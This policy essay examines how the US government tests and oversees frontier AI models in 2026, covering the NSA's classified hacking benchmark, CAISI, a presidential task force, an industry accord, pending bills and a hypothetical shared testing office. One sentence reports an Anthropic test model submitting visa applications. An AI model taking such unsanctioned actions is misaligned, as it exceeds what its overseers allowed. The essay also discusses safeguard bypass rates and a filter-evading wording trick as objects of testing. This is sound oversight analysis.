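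Section 3 of the order directs the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. They also set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. The NSA director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials.

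If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, not from the public release as some news reports do, so the public may have to wait longer. The developer and the government choose the partners together, but Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing them.

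The Commerce Department has a minor role. Under the text in the Federal Register, the three lead departments consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design the benchmark and the framework. The NSA director does not have to consult the secretary before designating a model, and the order does not mention CAISI.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous biological virus would not be a covered frontier model. Its developer would therefore have no 30-day review to join, though CAISI could still test the model under its own agreements.

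Section 3 does not authorize licensing, so officials could not use the new process to stop a release. But they could still use export controls, as they did later that month, because Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws.

### June 2026

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the administration used them to make Anthropic shut off its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, for 19 days. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was available only to a limited group for its first two weeks.

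The Commerce Department formally made the decision about Anthropic, but Transformer describes it as the result of a struggle among people close to the president. They included the White House's former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Wiles did not usually handle day-to-day AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) recounts that she listened to Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial system and helped reopen talks with Anthropic. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic, but his office had only a minor role in the decisions about both companies.

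If a rival's model could find the same flaws, blocking only Anthropic's would have done little to protect networks. CAISI had access to several companies' models and could have checked this, but officials have not published a comparison. The benchmark that the order called for was not due until August.

In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. The center kept testing models internally. The White House also had it take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, although this does not show that the agreements had ended.

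The Hindustan Times reports that the order was a victory for Cairncross and Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in testing. This helps explain why other officials complained that a new group was getting CAISI's work. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were working closely together on the president's AI plans. OpenAI, one of the companies under review, wanted the government to strengthen CAISI. It may have preferred a civilian office it already knew to a security agency that might delay its releases, so its support is only weak evidence that CAISI's tests were better.

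CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April, the White House removed the director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His replacement, Fall, resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has filled in since. In November, two former officials said that staff of the center, by then renamed CAISSI, had an informal reporting line to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current employees. The center had still not resumed publishing by then, although members of Congress had been asking why since August. Without new reports to compare with the old ones, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House is muting the center's findings or helping it get more attention.

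### Who runs the reviews?

The White House finished the voluntary AI framework by its August 1 deadline and then briefed companies on it. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the tests already under way (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). De Mooy writes that the White House has decided to keep the framework secret.

Later that month, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency wanted access to "all the models." According to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, he did not name the companies taking part or say whether the early-access process was fully running. But in October, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the Commerce Department was managing the voluntary reviews and had already used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

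These accounts are consistent if the NSA decides which models are covered and Commerce deals with the companies and organizes the tests. That division of labor would be reasonable, since CAISI already had the agreements and the NSA knows more about hacking. It would also give Commerce a larger role than the order suggests. The administration has not publicly explained who does what, so it is unclear whether the NSA sends its scores to CAISI or CAISI sends its findings to the NSA.

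The NSA wants to use the models as well as test them. Executive Gov's *Tim Kosiba* describes the agency's talks with developers as partly a way to acquire the best AI faster. Daily use of a model could teach the agency's testers a lot. But an agency that badly wants a new model may be reluctant to report a problem that would delay it.

The White House has told developers that the program excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Testers can still examine these after release without asking permission. But testing before release is probably more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. The exclusion also leaves a gap in any comparison, since officials could spend 30 days examining a closed model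 while an open one with similar hacking capabilities was already available.

### The argument over secret tests

The administration's case for putting security agencies in charge starts with models like Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws far faster than people can. Publishing the tests would let an adversary work out which attacks the government knows how to detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts this reason for classifying the benchmark, although she opposes much of the order.

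Sacks defended the order by arguing that it would not slow companies down. In Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he says developers can fit a 30-day review alongside their other pre-release work. He also says the process should apply only to models with a large jump in hacking ability, not to every minor update.

His second point is hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 on a 100-point benchmark and a new model scores 62. Under the order's wording, an update that scores 64 would also be a covered model because it is above the threshold. If officials skipped the review because the change was small, they could skip it again for each of the next five small updates, even if the last one scored 74. A rule that compared each update with the last version the government had tested would avoid this.

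Hickok mainly objects that the order makes an intelligence agency the judge of the most powerful models and lets it keep its judgments secret. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give GAO any role. Smaller companies and outside researchers cannot find out where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. She also doubts that foreign governments would trust an American spy agency to vouch for the AI they buy.

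De Mooy accepts that the government should review dangerous models before release and keep some technical details secret, but wants it to publish the rules. She points to American export controls, which for decades used public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's own methods stayed classified. She would also set a time limit for each review and let the developer release the model when it expired, unless officials named a legal power to stop the release. Developers would get written reasons and a way to appeal. She especially criticizes the list of roughly 100 organizations with early access, because nobody has published the criteria for joining it.

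If an exact threshold is published, a developer could adjust a model to score just below it. De Mooy makes a similar point about thresholds based on computing power, which companies can avoid by organizing training differently. Her case is stronger for publishing the number of models reviewed, the length of each review and the outcome, which would reveal almost nothing about the tests to an adversary. Congress could then see, for example, whether one company's reviews always took 30 days and another's took five.

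### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force, named after his administration's term for AI, on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. They report to Trump and Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

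The other members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, with Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as outside advisers, the Hindustan Times reports. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of a charter that Politico obtained, also lists the NSA and the health department. Under the charter, the task force examines risks to finance, energy, transport, farming and emergency services, with special attention to biological threats and the water supply. It must also consider civil liberties and the potential harm of too much regulation.

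The White House's AI task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which began the 120 days it has to report to the president (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report is therefore due around February 12, 2027. Wiles can extend the task force's life or give its functions to another agency.

At the first meeting, the members commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's council of science advisers and agreed to create a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Michael is to build the warning system, while Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the companies' voluntary safety commitments, according to *Super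 Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports.

The task force would learn from incident reports about problems across the industry that CAISSI's pre-release tests might miss. But these reports are a poor way to compare models. Suppose one company reports 12 incidents in 4 million uses of its model and another reports 3 in 500,000. The first has four times as many incidents but half the rate, at 3 per million uses compared with 6. Even the rates could mislead, because a company that looks harder for incidents will find more. The task force would need to know how each company monitors its models and have a common definition of an incident.

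Officials have not announced that the task force will receive test scores from CAISI or the NSA. It could probably get many of them, since the NSA is a member and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. Its members might still struggle to agree on what the scores mean. According to Curi, one camp, including Wiles and Bessent, has encouraged some oversight, while another, including Sacks and Michael, worries about slowing companies down.

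For now, the task force looks more like a coordinator than a central reviewer. Kupor suggested that it might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies, though he said it was too early to know. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan criticized the task force for lacking a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

### Auditors whom the companies hire

On September 29, a few days before Trump announced the task force, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promised controls that monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee the auditor and the team. Trump called the accord "morally binding,"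 but it imposes no legal penalty on companies that fall short.

The signatories are not the same companies as those with CAISI agreements.

| Company | CAISI testing agreement by May 2026 | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes, through Google DeepMind | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes, through its parent SpaceX |
| Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes |
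| Nvidia | No | Yes |

Officials met the six signatories on December 3 and agreed on deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

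An auditor under the accord judges whether a company's controls work, not how dangerous its model is. Suppose one company's control raises an alarm whenever a model contacts an outside computer, and another's does so only when a model sends data to one. Each company's auditor could truthfully report that the control worked as designed. But the second company would miss some incidents that the first would catch, and a reader of the two reports might think the companies were equally careful.

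Common standards would make the reports easier to compare. The companies may produce some, since they have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The government could reduce that risk by writing the standards itself, perhaps through CAISSI.

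The companies also choose and pay the auditors, who may not want to upset a client. Kupor thinks other pressures will keep them honest. He and other officials argue that audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law. A company that told investors its controls were sound after its auditor had found otherwise could be sued, for example. That threat should make directors take a bad report seriously, but it does not ensure that the government sees the report.

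Kupor told CNBC that the task force would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves. MeriTalk reports that he wants officials to be able to verify what the companies claim. Verification would work best if officials could read every auditor's report and ask CAISSI to repeat some of the checks. In November, according to ABC News, the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord. It can check the December dates, but the published terms do not require the auditors to send officials their findings.

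Suppose two companies each finish a model in early 2027 and an official wants to know which is more dangerous. The NSA could rank both on hacking with its classified benchmark. CAISSI could test both for biological risks, using versions without safeguards. Each company's auditor would know how well that company could stop its model from misbehaving, and would tell the company's board. A model with strong hacking skills and excellent controls might be safer than a weaker model with poor ones, so the official would need all three kinds of evidence for both companies. Clayton's task force is the most obvious group to combine this evidence, but it would have to ask for the audits.

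### Britain and Germany

The UK's AI Security Institute is the British government's main office for testing frontier models. Like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers and cannot block a release. It has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer, and closer links with the rest of its government. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the country's National Cyber Security Centre.

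The companies' documents suggest that the British institute has been more useful to them. OpenAI's account of its GPT-5.6 tests and Anthropic's account of its Mythos and Fable tests each list several weaknesses that the institute found, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported findings privately or in a classified setting. Even so, an American official would have had to ask the public to trust CAISI, without the specific, company-acknowledged flaws that a British official could cite.

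The British institute also publishes comparisons, such as its results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the simulated network attack. Having one main tester makes comparison easier because the same staff can run every model under the same conditions. But there may be no second reviewer to catch what the institute misses, though working with other countries' testers, as in the joint exercises, partly makes up for this. The institute also has an understanding with CAISI to share research and testing, but the Americans would presumably find a classified benchmark harder to share than CAISI's ordinary tests.

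British officials can see and compare American models only as long as the companies cooperate. In June 2026, their tests could inform the argument in Washington about Mythos, but the officials could not decide the outcome. The institute has no power to restrict a model's use in Britain, so the UK government could do so only under other laws.

Germany plans to split its institute between two agencies. This could give it two sets of experts, much as TRAINS does for CAISI. The agencies would need to negotiate access together so that developers do not give them different versions of the same model.

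## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI?

Most of the older tools for overseeing parallel programs depend on the government owning the programs. The Military Policy Committee could end work on the centrifuge in 1942 because the government was paying for it. Frontier developers raise most of their own money, keep their methods from one another, replace their models within weeks and sell systems that people use for almost anything. Each of these differences weakens some tools more than others.

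### The government is not paying

A portfolio board loses the most, because its main power is to move money. If officials decided that two companies were duplicating work, they could not cancel either program, and they would have little reason to, since investors bear most of the cost. The government can refuse to buy a model, but that may matter little to a company with many other customers.

A board could still allocate resources the government does control, such as testers' time and classified computers. Suppose a government testing center has ten testers and three new models arrive in the same month. Assigning six testers to the model with the largest jump in hacking ability and two to each of the others would be a small portfolio decision.

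Officials need legal power, rather than control of a budget, to stop a dangerous model. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) looked for an existing law that would let the president make companies submit models for vetting. They thought even the Defense Production Act was a poor fit. It lets the government prioritize defense contracts and collect information about industry, but Congress did not write it to make companies hand over models. A month later, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic shut off two models. Officials therefore have a way to block a model but no clear power to inspect it first, which makes it harder to base decisions on tests.

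The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would create a narrower power to stop models. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an unsupervised cyberattack that could seriously hurt more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, after which the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way, so officials probably could not use export controls for that purpose again.

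### Secrets between companies

The practice of using cleared reviewers carries over well. Someone who reviews two special access programs has to keep each one's secrets from the other's staff, and someone who tests two companies' models has much the same duty. But many of the people best able to judge a frontier model have worked for these companies or may want to. An engineer who tests one company's unreleased model and joins its rival six months later would still know what the tests showed. Rules against such moves would help, though strict ones would shrink an already small pool of testers.

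Companies will also want a legal promise of secrecy. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), information that developers give the government's testing center would be exempt from public records requests, and officials could not publish it without consent. The act would also bar every level of government from using that information to regulate the company's related activities. This should make companies more willing to cooperate, but if a developer told the center about a dangerous flaw, the Commerce Department might have to learn of it some other way before acting. The ban covers what companies provide, so it may not apply to results the center produces itself.

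An inventory needs new legal power. The Pentagon can order the military services to list their programs, but a company can omit a model from a voluntary list if only its own staff use it. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register with the Commerce Department and to summarize, normally every three months, the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The register would name companies, their owners and their contacts but not their models, so officials would have to piece together a list of models from other reports.

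### Models that change within weeks

An annual review, like the one the Pentagon gives its secret programs, would be too infrequent for frontier AI. Even the reports required by the FRONTIER Act, which outside verifiers would issue on the largest developers at least every six months, could fall behind. A company that updated its model every six weeks would release about four versions between reports. The bill would also require a verifier to send a new report within seven days of determining that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, but the verifier is unlikely to notice the change if nobody is testing the new versions.

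A common test can still work for frontier AI if it is ready before the model arrives. Ball and Frazier suggest testing for two or three weeks before release, which is probably too short to design a good test but long enough to run one. Testers could also give every update a short version of the test and run the full version only on updates that score much higher than the previous one. If the short version had only 50 tasks, a score near 50 percent would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so it would reliably detect only large improvements.

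### No single goal

The Lewis committee could compare methods by how many kilograms of bomb material each would produce in a month. A frontier model writes software, answers medical questions and finds security flaws, so no equivalent measure can rank models overall. Officials who are not choosing one model to fund can usually do without such a ranking. They need to know whether each model is dangerously good at hacking or biology, how well its safeguards hold and whether several models share a weakness. A common test can help answer each question separately.

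The FRONTIER Act would bring back an overall judgment, because it treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two verifiers could run the same tests, agree that a model's expected harm is $10 billion, and still disagree about whether to pass it because one values its benefits at $20 billion and the other at $5 billion. More testing for dangers would not settle that disagreement.

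### What the main proposals would change

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes keeping Executive Order 14409's voluntary process but adding an outside check. Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Liu wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and limits on their outside work mean they don't rely on developers' money. But they rely on government sponsors, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so they may find it harder to contradict the agency than a company. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get models early.

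Ball and Frazier, who wrote a month before the order, wanted CAISI to do the testing and pass warnings to CISA, the cybersecurity agency. If a serious incident seemed imminent, CISA's director could use an existing emergency fund to help states, companies and others protect themselves. If tests showed that a model could break into water plants' control systems, for example, the plants would have two or three weeks to prepare, even though nobody could block the release. Ball and Frazier think companies would take part to avoid compulsory rules or the blame for an attack. That seems plausible for companies that already work with CAISI, but a developer expecting a bad result has the most reason to stay out.

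The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the testing center, CAISI, into law for five years and authorize $20 million a year. Transformer reports that lawmakers wanted more money but a House rule on spending stopped them. The director could send findings directly to the National Security Council, a power that might have given CAISI more influence over the Anthropic decision in June. The center would have to compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries, but it would not have to compare American companies with one another.

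Obernolte and Trahan's earlier, more ambitious draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI and had it license private "independent verification organizations" to audit large developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. CAISI would have left NIST but stayed in the Commerce Department. They later split the draft into separate bills. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, contains the draft's main safety rules and makes a new under secretary of commerce responsible for licensing. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier.

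The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private verifiers can adapt faster than a federal regulator. They would also have a reason to be careful, because a verifier could lose its license if a model it approved turned out to be too risky. But the developer would choose its verifier, and the bill would protect verifiers from most lawsuits. Each verifier would also propose its own tests, which would make them less likely to all miss the same danger but would leave officials with reports they could not compare. The under secretary could make the reports easier to compare by requiring every verifier to include a few common tests.

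| Proposal | See | Compare | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Outside experts would examine the classified assessments | Better checks on the hacking benchmark, but nothing on other dangers | Agencies would still decide which models the order covers |
| Ball and Frazier | Models that companies volunteer before release | Yes, if several companies take part | CISA could help defenders, but nobody could stop a release |
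| AI Security and Innovation Act | Models that companies volunteer, including in classified tests | American systems against foreign ones; American rivals only if the director chooses | No, but the director could advise the White House |
| Great American AI Act draft | Verifiers' audits and companies' incident reports | Only if verifiers used common tests | CAISI could revoke a verifier's license |
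| FRONTIER Act | Full reports on the largest developers | As in the draft, but the under secretary could order new assessments to check findings | The commerce secretary could suspend a model in an emergency |

None of the bills was law in early December 2026. The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act by 29 votes to 0 in June, and AIP's tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no later action. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a possible December floor vote on a combined package. Instead, its sponsors were still rewriting it in late November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the new version would let stronger state laws stand, but the sponsors had not released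 the full text.

Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto by President Trump if every member voted. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for safety rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

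### One national project

Another way to avoid supervising rival companies would be to replace them with one project. In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The government would give multiyear contracts to leading AI, cloud computing and data center companies. The commission did not call for the companies to merge, and a program modeled on the Manhattan Project would not require a merger, since that project pursued several methods at once.

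In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought examined merging all Western AGI projects into one. They thought a merger would end the race among Western companies, but its effect on the race with China was unclear. The United States might feel able to slow down, or China might speed up in response. Security could improve because the government could concentrate its defenses on one project, or worsen because spies might attack that project sooner and harder.

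Hadshar and Davidson worried mainly about power, because the leaders of a single project would have no Western competitor to limit them and the rest of the world might get less access to advanced AI. They concluded, with a lot of uncertainty, that a merger would probably do more harm than good. They thought it more useful to make either arrangement safer than to push for a merger.

Others challenged the commission's idea of a race. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that if superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, its rivals would have reason to attack before that country built it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a crash program would be hard to hide and would invite sabotage. These objections are weaker against a merger meant only to make companies easier to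 supervise, but China might not believe that was its purpose.

A single government-funded project would be easier to inspect and stop, because officials could demand its records and cut its budget, as they can with a weapons program. But with no other developers for comparison, they would find it harder to tell whether a dangerous ability was unusual or whether better safeguards were possible. In 2026, British testers could compare Anthropic's Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack because rival companies had built them. A single project could keep competing teams, but teams with the same leaders, data and suppliers would be more likely to make the same mistakes. The officials judging the project might also have promised that it would succeed.

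Easier oversight is therefore a weak reason to merge the companies. Congress could give officials access to several companies' models and the power to stop them, but it could not easily recreate independent rivals after a merger. The main reason for a single project would have to be security or ending a race, and Hadshar and Davidson found that a single project could strengthen or weaken security and could ease or intensify the race with China.

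### Three companies and one reviewer

Suppose a law requires companies A, B and C to submit unreleased models to one testing office, which may not reveal one company's secrets to another. The office removes the safeguards and gives each model the same 100 hacking tasks. It considers a score of at least 60 dangerous. It then restores the safeguards and tries 1,000 times to get around them.

| | A | B | C |
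|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks solved, out of 100 | 72 | 64 | 41 |
| Successful attempts to get around safeguards, out of 1,000 | 20 | 90 | 30 |

B's model is probably the most worrying, although A's is better at hacking. The testers also find that A and B use the same supplier's filter to catch dangerous requests, and that one wording trick gets past it. A has told the office in confidence about a training method that helps keep its failure rate low.

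The office might try to protect the companies by publishing only the average hacking score, which is 59. But the three scores must then add up to 177, so A can subtract its own 72 and learn that B and C scored 105 between them. If C has advertised its score of 41, A now knows that B scored 64. Announcing that two of the three models reached the danger level would not hide much either, because C would know that its own model had not and that both its rivals' models had. The FRONTIER Act could have the same problem, because it relies on anonymous, combined figures in the under secretary's reports on safety incidents to Congress and the president.

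A better approach is to agree before testing on what the office will publish under each company's name. The office could safely publish the general design of the tests, the number of models it reviewed and how long each review took. Once a model was on sale, the office could also publish how often the model's safeguards failed, because customers could measure that themselves. It should keep the wording trick secret until the companies had fixed the filter. Scores from the versions without safeguards are more sensitive, so the office might publish only whether each was low, medium or high, and only with the company's consent.

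B should get its own scores and the records of all 90 successful attempts. The office cannot tell B about A's training method, even though B could use it. The office can set B a target, but if it picks 2 percent because A achieved that, B may guess that a rival has already reached it. A target that the office set for everyone before testing would reveal less.

The office's own testers found the wording trick, so the office can warn all three companies about it, but should not say who uses the filter. If A had reported the trick in confidence, the office would need A's consent or a law that allowed safety warnings without that consent. The testers' questions can also reveal secrets. If they suddenly asked B about an unusual training method, B might guess that a competitor was using it. The office could reduce this risk by sending every company the same questions on a fixed schedule.

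Ministers, or cabinet secretaries in the United States, should see the full table with the companies' names, the margins of error and the warning about the shared filter. They do not need A's training method or any company's code. The office could advise them to let C release its model, have A and B fix the filter before releasing theirs, and have B also improve its other safeguards. If each company had hired a different verifier, each verifier could have reported accurately on its own client without anyone noticing that A and B had the same weakness.

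The ministers might still be unable to make B wait. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend B's model only if the catastrophic risk was imminent, and a 9 percent failure rate might not prove that. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes outside verifiers, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close such gaps earlier. B could then face a deadline for fixing its safeguards and a fine for missing it.
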